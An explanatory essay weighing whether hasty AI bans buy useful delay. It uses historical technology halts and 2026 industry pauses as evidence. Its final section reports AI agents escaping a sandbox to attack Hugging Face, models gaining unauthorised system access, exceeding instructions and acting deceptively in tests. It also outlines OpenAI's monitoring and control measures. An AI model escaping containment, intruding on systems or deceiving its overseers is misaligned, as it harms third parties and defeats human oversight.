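# Whether Panic-Driven Bans on AI Buy Useful Time, and How Far Delay Changes the Odds of a Good Long-Term Outcome

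## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A ban on artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal prohibition on developing, training or using some class of AI systems. Governments could adopt one after years of negotiation, or within weeks of an accident or attack that frightened the public. People who fear that very advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity have long disagreed about whether a hurried ban would do much good. Sceptics argue that it would postpone superintelligence by some years, but that nobody would have worked out how to make such a system safe by the time the ban collapsed or governments lifted it. Development would then resume, and humanity would face the same danger later.

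Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay that calls for laws to halt AI before it reaches superintelligence, describes two ways AI could get there. Researchers might find a breakthrough that takes AI directly to a superhuman level, or language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, might become good enough at modifying their own design, with only partial understanding of it, to produce a smarter AI, which would then produce an even smarter one. In the second case, the final progress to superintelligence could be quick.

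Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because developers can correct a weaker system when they catch it misbehaving, but a more capable one might conceal the fault or resist correction. A chatbot that mostly does what its users ask is therefore not proof that anyone has solved alignment for systems more capable than their developers, which is the sense that matters for a ban.

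Catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI. A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would not be a catastrophe in this sense, though it might well set off a ban.

No AI system in late 2026 is a superintelligence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes current systems as not deadly on the scale of a superintelligence, though their capability is growing fast and has risen above earlier trend lines. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026), one contributor to a study of human resilience expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless something changes its course. A single forecast is weak evidence about the date, but the date affects how much a delay would help. A one-year delay would add a fifth to the time available for safety work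 if five years remain, but only a fortieth if forty remain, and hardly anyone would accept a ban for so small a gain.

### A forum exchange from 2010

The argument is older than the systems it now concerns. A version of it appears in the comments beneath *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Its author was Jonah S., then a graduate student in mathematics, who called the post his own on 18 August 2010 in a comment on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010). The post itself has little to do with bans. Jonah S. complained that staff of the Singularity Institute, a research group now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made grandiose claims that put sensible people off the whole subject of human extinction. (In 2014 he added a note saying that he had worked from a somewhat unrepresentative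 picture of the institute.)

The discussion of bans began with a July 2010 message to an outside mailing list, in which the sociologist James J. Hughes wrote that he could not understand people who were 75 percent certain that AI would annihilate humanity and yet did not wage a desperate political and military struggle to stop the research. A commenter in the thread beneath *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, who put the chance of death by AI at 75 percent or more, answered that such a struggle could not hold AI back indefinitely and that "trying would be utter folly". Someone objected that the struggle would be worth it if it gave a safe project a little extra time to finish ahead of the dangerous ones. The reply was that stamping out research would gain "a few years" but turn a 75 percent chance of ruin into a near certainty. The reply included no reason why the odds should get so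 much worse, but it did include one exception. A forced delay might help if it lasted until scientists could make uploads, meaning working copies of human minds in software, since these would keep something close to the morals of the people they came from and might be better at solving the problem.

Another participant disputed the estimate of a few years, arguing that AI research is hard and that a serious global ban would make communication, collaboration, recruitment and funding much harder. Existing researchers worked in the open and would be the easiest to track, the participant said, so any new work would have to come from newcomers. The participant could imagine a ban gaining ten years, with a similar amount of political force going into a project to speed up uploads. But they conceded that the will for a ban might form only once AGI was so close that a ban would be "worse than worthless".

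That worry is the problem of the panic-driven ban, stated some years before any government had reason to consider one. Nobody in the exchange offered data, and both "a few years" and "ten years" were guesses. The participants disagreed about how long a ban would last and whether the extra time would help. Later versions of the dispute often treat these separate questions as one.

### Panic-driven bans and prepared pauses

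A panic-driven ban is a broad prohibition adopted quickly after an alarming event, with little preparation for enforcing it or using the delay. A prepared pause is a halt or slowdown designed in advance, with enforcement, a plan for safety work and conditions for ending it. The table gives a typical case of each.

| | Panic-driven ban | Prepared pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A frightening event, with a vote or decree soon after | Conditions fixed beforehand, such as a system failing a danger test |
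| Target | Whatever the public fears that month, perhaps "AI" as a whole | The specific work that leads towards superintelligence |
| Geographic scope | The country that took fright, perhaps with some allies | Every country able to build leading systems, by agreement |
| Enforcement | Existing police and regulators, with no new powers or staff | Inspectors, records of chips and penalties, ready on the first day |
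| Use of the time | No plan | Funded safety research, with a test for when to resume |

Real measures could fall anywhere between these columns. A government might pass a hasty law and then spend a year building a competent inspectorate. A measure's severity is also separate from how carefully it is prepared. The worldwide shutdown that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, demanded in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* would be stricter than most pauses, but governments could still prepare for it carefully.

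It is hard to decide what a ban should forbid. Lawmakers could forbid writing a program meant to become an AGI, hiring someone to write one, or conspiring to do so. Courts would then have to judge intentions, as they already do when they separate murder from manslaughter, but a company could always describe its project as something more modest. Lawmakers could instead forbid a measurable activity, such as any training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) that uses more than a set amount of computing power. An inspector can check computing power far more easily than a motive, but the limit goes out of date as methods improve.

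A law can slow research even if a determined group could evade it. Scientists generally like to publish and to feel that their society approves of their work, so a ban might still drive many others into different work. How many leave, and for how long, depends a good deal on whether the neighbouring country has the same law.

### How much time, and what the time is worth

Nominal delay is how long a ban is in force. Effective delay is how much later superintelligence first arrives anywhere in the world than it would have without the ban. If one country's ban lasts three years but a rival still reaches superintelligence on the original date, the nominal delay is three years and the effective delay is zero.

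Algorithmic progress and overhang can reduce the time gained by even a worldwide ban. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If researchers halve the computation a system needs, a laboratory that could not train it within the legal limit last year may be able to do so this year. Overhang is the chips, data or methods that accumulate during a ban and allow unusually fast progress once it ends. For example, factories may keep making chips that nobody is allowed to use for large training runs during the ban, and laboratories can start using them all as soon as it ends.

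An invented case shows how the losses add up. Suppose superintelligence is five years away at the ordinary pace, and governments ban the relevant work for three years. Permitted research and secret projects continue at half speed, so by the end of the ban they have covered one and a half years' worth of the road, and three and a half remain. Thanks to the stockpiled chips, developers finish that remainder in three years. Superintelligence arrives after six years where it would have arrived after five. As a sum:

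effective delay = nominal delay − progress during the ban − time regained afterwards
= 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 year

The last term can also be negative. If a ban scatters experienced teams and scares off investors, work may restart slowly, and the effective delay could be longer than the nominal one.

The other quantity is the fall in the chance of catastrophe for each year of effective delay. Say it is 5 percentage points, so that one year's postponement takes the chance from 40 percent to 35. The three-year ban above then lowers the risk by 5 points, because it bought one effective year:

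fall in risk = effective delay × fall per year = 1 × 5 = 5 percentage points

Multiplying by the nominal delay would give 15 points, three times the ban's actual value. And even a ban that held superintelligence back for a full ten years would not lower the chance of catastrophe if a year of delay was worth nothing. To decide whether to act, a government therefore needs to estimate both how long a ban would actually delay superintelligence and how much each year of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe.

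The value of a year's delay depends partly on how the danger arises. State hazard is risk that accumulates for as long as systems of a given capability exist. Suppose the best system at the start of a freeze gives criminals a one in a thousand chance each month of causing a disaster. A one-year freeze then carries a risk of about 1.2 percent, and a two-year freeze about 2.4 percent. Step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. One example is switching on a superintelligence with a hidden flaw in its goals. Waiting from 2031 to 2036 reduces that risk only if someone uses the extra years to find the flaw. A ban prolongs exposure to the state hazard of existing systems and postpones the step hazard of the next advance.

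Background risk is the yearly chance of disaster from causes other than superintelligence, such as war or engineered disease. One participant in the 2010 thread joked that a ban would lower the 75 percent figure because humanity might go extinct in another way first. The definition of catastrophe covers only disasters that AI causes, so a delay can reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of a good future. If background risk is half a percent a year, a one-year delay that cut the risk from AI by 5 percentage points would raise the chance of a good future by roughly 4.5 points, assuming that a safe superintelligence would otherwise have ended those other dangers.

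### Three possible shapes

So far we have assumed that risk falls by a fixed number of points for each year of delay, but that is only one possibility. Risk might decline steadily because each year brings somewhat better safety methods, better laws and more people who understand the problem. It might stay the same until researchers find a solution to alignment, and then drop. Or it might not change at all, if the danger comes from something delay doesn't affect, such as developers resuming work with the same haste regardless of what people have learned in the meantime.

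The table gives invented figures for each shape, starting from a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. In the middle column the solution takes four extra years to find.

| Effective delay | Steady decline | No change until a solution | No change at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 year | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 years | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 years | 15% | 15% | 40% |

The steady decline and the late drop both produce a fall of 25 points over five years, an average of 5 points a year. But a ban that adds only one effective year yields a fall of 5 points under the steady decline and none under the late drop. An average taken over a long delay can therefore be badly misleading about a short one.

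Someone who cannot tell which of the three curves is right can still put a value on a ban. In a GiveWell blog discussion about donations to reduce extinction risk, Paul Crowley pointed out that a donor need not be confident of reducing the risk, as long as the expected reduction, averaged over the possibilities, is not negligible. By the same reasoning, a person who gave even odds to steady decline and to no change at all would value one effective year of delay at 2.5 points. Jonah S. agreed with Crowley in principle, but replied that in practice one has to take special care to check that the effort makes a positive difference at all. That check is important for a ban because delay could also raise the risk, as the commenter who spoke of a near certainty believed it would, and none of the three curves includes that possibility.

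## What happened when other technologies were banned or halted in alarm

Governments and scientists have halted other technologies out of fear, and those halts are evidence about how much time a ban gains and how people use it. One pause in genetics lasted seven months, while the near-worldwide refusal to clone human beings has lasted nearly thirty years.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from two different organisms, a method called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, gathered a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and on 26 July they published an open letter in the journal *Science*. It asked researchers to pause only the most dangerous experiments, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Many scientists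 protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

Berg's group had also decided that the halt would last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and worked out ways to contain them. About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They estimated the risk of different experiments and set precautions to match, as Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* recounts. Participants acted partly out of self-interest. Berg recalled that they acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, and one speaker warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and legislation. Research then resumed,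 and the conference led to formal guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

Nobody broke the pause, so no country pulled ahead during those seven months. Commercial plans continued. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, midway through the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The effective delay was therefore probably seven months at most, and the field emerged with working safety rules.

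The Asilomar approach equated physical containment with safety, Marken observes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an account of discussions held fifty years later. That makes little sense for organisms that people mean to release, such as genetically modified (GM) crops.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

GM food reached European shops in the 1990s, soon after "mad cow disease" had damaged public trust in food regulators. Consumers worried about their health and about the crops' effect on wild plants and insects. Five member states, the European Commission or both kept applications for approval from reaching a decision, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The European Union never passed a ban, and when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO),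 the European side denied that any moratorium existed.

USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* says a WTO panel found that the EU had a moratorium on biotech approvals between June 1999 and August 2003. A summary from the National Agricultural Law Center puts the start in October 1998. August 2003 is when the WTO set up the panel, so the moratorium may have ended later. It therefore lasted at least four years and two months, or close to five years if it began in October 1998. Six member states also kept national restrictions on some products that the EU had already approved.

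GM crop development continued outside the EU. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* reports that the three complaining countries together grew 80 percent of the world's GM crops. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reports a claim by American industry groups, which had an interest in the dispute, that the moratorium cost US exporters some $300 million a year. But Europe's caution may have spread. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the US told the WTO panel that the moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in GM products and impede research.

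The EU used the moratorium to rewrite its approval law in 2001 and to add rules on labelling and traceability in 2003. Approvals started again, but the new procedures did not settle the argument. Lieberman and Zito point out in *Contested frames* that GM foods were still not readily available in the EU four years after the WTO's 2006 ruling. European shoppers thus went without GM foods for far longer than the moratorium lasted, while the delay to GM crops worldwide was probably small.

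### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nobody has completed a US reactor begun after 1978, except for two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which builders started in 2013. The accident often blamed for ending American reactor construction, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, happened in 1979, so the dates don't quite fit. This history comes from *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

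The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been tightening its safety rules for years, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Campaigners could not get Congress to ban nuclear power, even after the Three Mile Island accident, but the result was still close to a 35-year moratorium. AI Impacts estimates that this cost the country tens of billions of dollars a year and caused thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths annually through air pollution from coal and gas plants.

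Germany's nuclear phase-out comes closer to a panic-driven ban. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided on a slow phase-out some years earlier, but Angela Merkel's government reversed the decision. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. After mass protests, Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor by 2022. Germany had 17 reactors, according to CNAS (2025), an American security think tank. Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures only slightly, to April 2023.

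Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 planned new reactors, but after Fukushima 94 percent of voters rejected the plan. Japan took its reactors offline after the accident and has since restarted some of them.

These decisions applied only within the countries that made them. France, which had embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, still gets about 70 percent of its electricity from it, and South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. But the technology suffered to some degree everywhere. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' review of three case studies, explains that builders learn by building. With fewer plants and fewer small design experiments, engineers learned more slowly how to make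 reactors cheap and safe.

Stricter rules on reactors were a kind of safety work, but a ban does little to resolve the concerns that led to it. Germany closed its plants without opening a permanent store for its most radioactive waste. According to one estimate that AI Impacts cites, closing half the German reactors led to $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths a year. The same estimate valued the benefits of less waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion a year.

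### The pause on gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function experiments alter a virus, for example to make it more contagious or deadlier, so that scientists can learn what nature might produce. Two 2012 papers on H5N1 bird flu alarmed many experts. In 2014 two US government laboratories had accidents, one with anthrax and one with bird flu. A few months later, on 17 October, the government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gives both dates.

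The halt was narrower than its reputation suggests. It initially stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Privately funded work could continue. The pause also affected research abroad that relied on American grants. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, had won approval for bird flu studies before they were put on hold, and he hoped to resubmit them in 2017.

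A government advisory board on biosecurity used the pause in gain-of-function research to commission a 1,000-page risk-benefit assessment, hold two symposia through the National Academies and produce a white paper on ethics, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The result was a six-page framework with eight criteria for funding.

It did not settle the dispute over whether such work should happen at all. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" but objected to one of its tests, which asks whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. He argued that applicants would always pass, because only the dangerous experiment can establish whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between mammals. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the advisory board, complained that the framework left open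 how much detail scientists should publish. Tom Inglesby, a health security expert, would have preferred to see the new reviews working before the pause ended.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The prospect of cloned babies caused immediate alarm. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001 and many other countries also banned it, though the United States has no federal ban. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005.

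Many people expected these efforts to fail. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *WIRED* routinely presented human cloning as a future people should get used to. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in *WIRED* that fear of clones was "just another form of racism".

Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The underlying science advanced, and researchers in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody used the prohibition to make human cloning safe, and many opponents of cloning would have objected to a safe version too. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts cloning and the genetic alteration of humans among the valuable technologies that countries barely pursued, without any explicit agreement among themselves. When a scientist in China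 edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

### Why some halts lasted decades

None of these halts ended within weeks or collapsed because of cheating. The table compares them by the conditions that might explain how long they lasted. Nobody has measured these conditions on a common scale, so all the entries except the lengths are rough judgements.

| Halt | Length | Pressure to resume | Substitutes | Detection | Others able to proceed |
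|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Strong among scientists, growing in business | None for the method | Hard | A small field that complied |
| GM approvals in the EU | 4 to 5 years | Strong from exporters, weak from shoppers | Ordinary crops | Easy | Many, and they did |
| US reactor building | About 35 years | Moderate | Coal and gas | Very easy | Many, and some did |
| German nuclear phase-out | No end date | Moderate | Coal, gas, renewables | Very easy | Many, and some did |
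| Gain-of-function funding | 3 years 2 months | Moderate, from a few laboratories | Safer experiments, for some questions | Easy for grants, hard for private work | Laboratories with other money |
| Human cloning | Nearly 30 years so far | Weak | Other fertility treatment | Moderate | Many, but they abstained |

The technologies that were halted for decades all had substitutes, and few people stood to make a fortune by ending the halts. German households could use electricity from coal instead of uranium, and American utilities could burn gas without paying for much of the harm from dirtier air. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason for doubt about its own cases, which also include schemes to cool the planet and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The benefits at stake ran to hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but it is unclear how much any company could have captured,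 whereas AI companies already expect to capture a great deal.

Whether people complied depended less on how easily inspectors could catch offenders. Outsiders would have struggled to spot a forbidden recombinant DNA experiment in 1974, yet everyone obeyed the pause. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases of private actors restraining themselves in ways comparable to AI. According to the paper, such restraint is more likely when the field is small, the danger is vivid, the government looks ready to step in, and journals and respected scientists support it. Berg's group had nearly all of these advantages, which helps to explain why the pause held. AI now employs far more people in far more organisations, so compliance would depend more on inspection. Inspectors would find AI training harder to spot than a half-built reactor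 because, as AI Impacts notes, a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

The table barely covers military value, which may be the condition that matters most for AI. Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which examine early attempts to control the bomb. Before the first test, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep discoveries about fission secret, with limited or ambiguous success. Soviet spies later penetrated the American bomb project. In the late 1940s, great powers seriously discussed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to lock in American dominance.

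The alarm after Hiroshima made a radical proposal respectable for a few years but did not make rivals trust one another. Smaller states showed restraint more often. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That is an achievement, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one capable state behaved as the Soviet Union did.

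### Whether anyone used the time

The two shortest halts produced the most safety work, and in both cases the organisers had planned that work from the start. Berg's letter tied the moratorium to a conference. The US government paired its funding pause with a formal review of risks and benefits. The phase-outs of nuclear power and the bans on cloning included no such work, because their supporters wanted the technology gone. These are only a handful of cases, and the easier problems may have attracted the better plans. Still, the pattern suggests that a long ban does not produce safety research by itself.

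The problem behind the recombinant DNA pause was also much easier to solve than alignment. Biologists already knew how to handle dangerous microbes, with sealed cabinets, filtered air and careful procedure, so those at the conference mostly had to decide which experiments needed which precautions. Experts on gain-of-function research had a harder question to settle, whether the knowledge is worth the danger of getting it, and they still disagreed after more than three years of study. Alignment researchers given a year or two would have to develop a method that does not yet exist.

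A hasty ban can last longer than people usually expect, as Germany's nuclear phase-out shows. The government acted quickly under pressure from protesters, and its decision survived twelve years, a change of chancellor and an energy crisis. Regulators' incentives can also prolong a halt. AI Impacts observes that officials take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well and no punishment for refusing something good. So a panic-driven ban on AI might last a long time in the countries that adopt it, and the bigger uncertainty would be what other countries do.

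### Scholars of restraint and their critics

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argues that slowing a technology is ordinary, though many people in AI safety once treated it as either hopeless or extreme. She lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics seem to have drastically slowed, including nuclear energy, GM food, fracking, human cloning and large parts of medical research. For example, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

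Grace also doubts that the economic pull towards new technology is as strong as people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. She suspects that people who dismiss delay treat anything short of permanent as worthless, when "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities". This is a fair reply to the view that a temporary ban must be useless, but it doesn't show how much a temporary ban on AI would achieve.

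Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, rejects the lesson drawn from such lists. It argues that nuclear power proves little, because societies can easily restrain a technology when substitutes work about as well. Mechanize says the proper test is a technology with unique and overwhelming advantages, such as nuclear weapons, which societies failed to restrain. It believes AI belongs in that class because any nation that declined to use it would fall far behind. *Technocalvinism*, a rebuttal by Drago, presents Mechanize's argument at length.

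Drago answers that people can create substitutes. Fossil fuels had no good rival for a long time, but governments and investors paid for renewable energy before it was competitive, and it now costs about the same as fossil fuels. He also objects that the theory can't be refuted, since its defenders can always say that an unused technology must have lacked a decisive advantage.

Mechanize is more convincing about the cases themselves. The longest halts had substitutes, and renewable energy took decades of subsidy. A substitute for superintelligence would also have to meet military as well as commercial needs. But the company is arguing about permanent renunciation. It concedes that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and a ban meant to gain time for safety research requires no more than that.

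### Why the comparison with AI is loose

Any list of halted technologies is a selected sample. Writers who want to prove that restraint is possible look for successes, and Asilomar has become famous as one. Historians are less likely to write about a moratorium that lapsed after a month. The bias also runs the other way, because weapons that states built are hard to overlook, while a weapon that a committee decided against may be recorded only in an archive. Nobody knows how many attempts to halt a technology there have been, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases.

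Causes are uncertain even in the well-documented cases. American reactor building had begun to falter before the accident that supposedly stopped it, and a utility might have chosen cheap gas anyway. The physical difficulty of human cloning may be part of the reason there are no cloned babies. If so, the bans delayed these technologies by less than the raw durations suggest.

Hatz argues that comparing two poorly matched technologies can still be useful, because learning that a past policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* takes the opposite view: "Historical analogy is blind to unprecedented change". Two differences between AI and earlier technologies are especially important for a ban.

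One difference between nuclear power and AI is how incomplete a ban can be and still reduce the risk. The danger from reactors grows roughly with their number, so when Germany closed 17, it removed their share of the risk regardless of what France did. If a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a ban that stopped 95 percent of projects might leave most of the danger in place. AI Impacts concludes that in that case, rules as successful as those on nuclear power would still not be adequate.

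The other is that none of these technologies speeds up its own development. A modified tomato does not help anyone modify the next one, and an idle reactor design stays as it is until engineers return to it. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors, so a laboratory that kept working in secret, or in a country without a ban, could widen its lead quickly even during a short halt. Halting sales would also slow AI less than it slowed reactors, because developers can test and improve an AI system without releasing it.

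## What restrictions on AI have done so far

Restrictions on AI have been much shorter and narrower than the halts to reactor building or human cloning. By late October 2026, no government was known to have stopped anyone from training frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. A regulator had blocked one chatbot in one country for four weeks. AI companies imposed most of the other pauses on parts of their own work in 2026, after their systems broke into other organisations' computers.

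### Italy's block and the six-month letter, 2023

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to stop processing Italians' personal data. A fault had recently exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check whether its users were children. OpenAI cut off Italian users, then restored their access to ChatGPT on 28 April after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

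Italy's ban on ChatGPT almost certainly did not delay superintelligence, since OpenAI's research in California continued throughout. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people began using tools that get around such blocks. The Italian regulator wanted better privacy terms and got them within a month.

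Nine days before the Italian order, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for something much closer to a ban. The institute called on every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and entrepreneur Elon Musk. Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide shutdown was a response to this letter, which he thought asked for too little.

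No leading laboratory announced a pause. Before the six months were up, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had released a new model, and Musk had announced his own AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not claim to be following it. Berg's letter had asked a small field to give up a few experiments, whereas the 2023 letter asked competing companies to stop their main business even though each had good reason to expect the others to carry on.

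### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Anthropic checked its own records in response to the news, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

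Both companies then suspended some reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe its summer pauses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's pauses, including an April freeze unrelated to the July incidents. The table lists these alongside two later decisions at OpenAI.

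| Measure | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks used in RL | About a month | Testing and repair of those tasks |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and customer products |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | One run, for future versions of its Astra model | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
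| Anthropic, after its July report | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests using AI agents |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | No new date | Further training of the underlying model |

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, observes that neither company came close to what campaigners mean by a pause, though both suspended the parts of their work they could not trust. OpenAI's strictest step, taken straight after the attack, was to stop running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else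 could resume.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down in August. Early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's own rules, this is a Critical capability that requires stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February.

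The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying it was slowing it down (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how many weeks the extra work added.

Press accounts disagree about why OpenAI paused training in September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second account fits the dates better. The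 Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so OpenAI must have paused by about 20 September, before it disclosed the incidents on government sites.

The September pause has ended, but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, three weeks after it restarted training. During those weeks, any competitor or government that wanted to match the pause would have believed that OpenAI might still be pausing.

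OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, affected a product more than research. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* (Asianet Newsable) reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. The company therefore kept most of what it had built, although customers lost a product in October. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out.

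### How the companies used the time

OpenAI spent most of the summer pause on containment and monitoring. Engineers put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code, and separated risky work from the internet so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach it. They also extended monitoring, so that detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work.

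OpenAI also did some alignment work. It says it improved the rewards used in training to discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably, and trained models to be more honest about their actions. It moved safety research into the new, more secure systems before other work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller pause that followed a similar pattern. After limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that its tests had missed, the company suspended access and built new tests from those failures.

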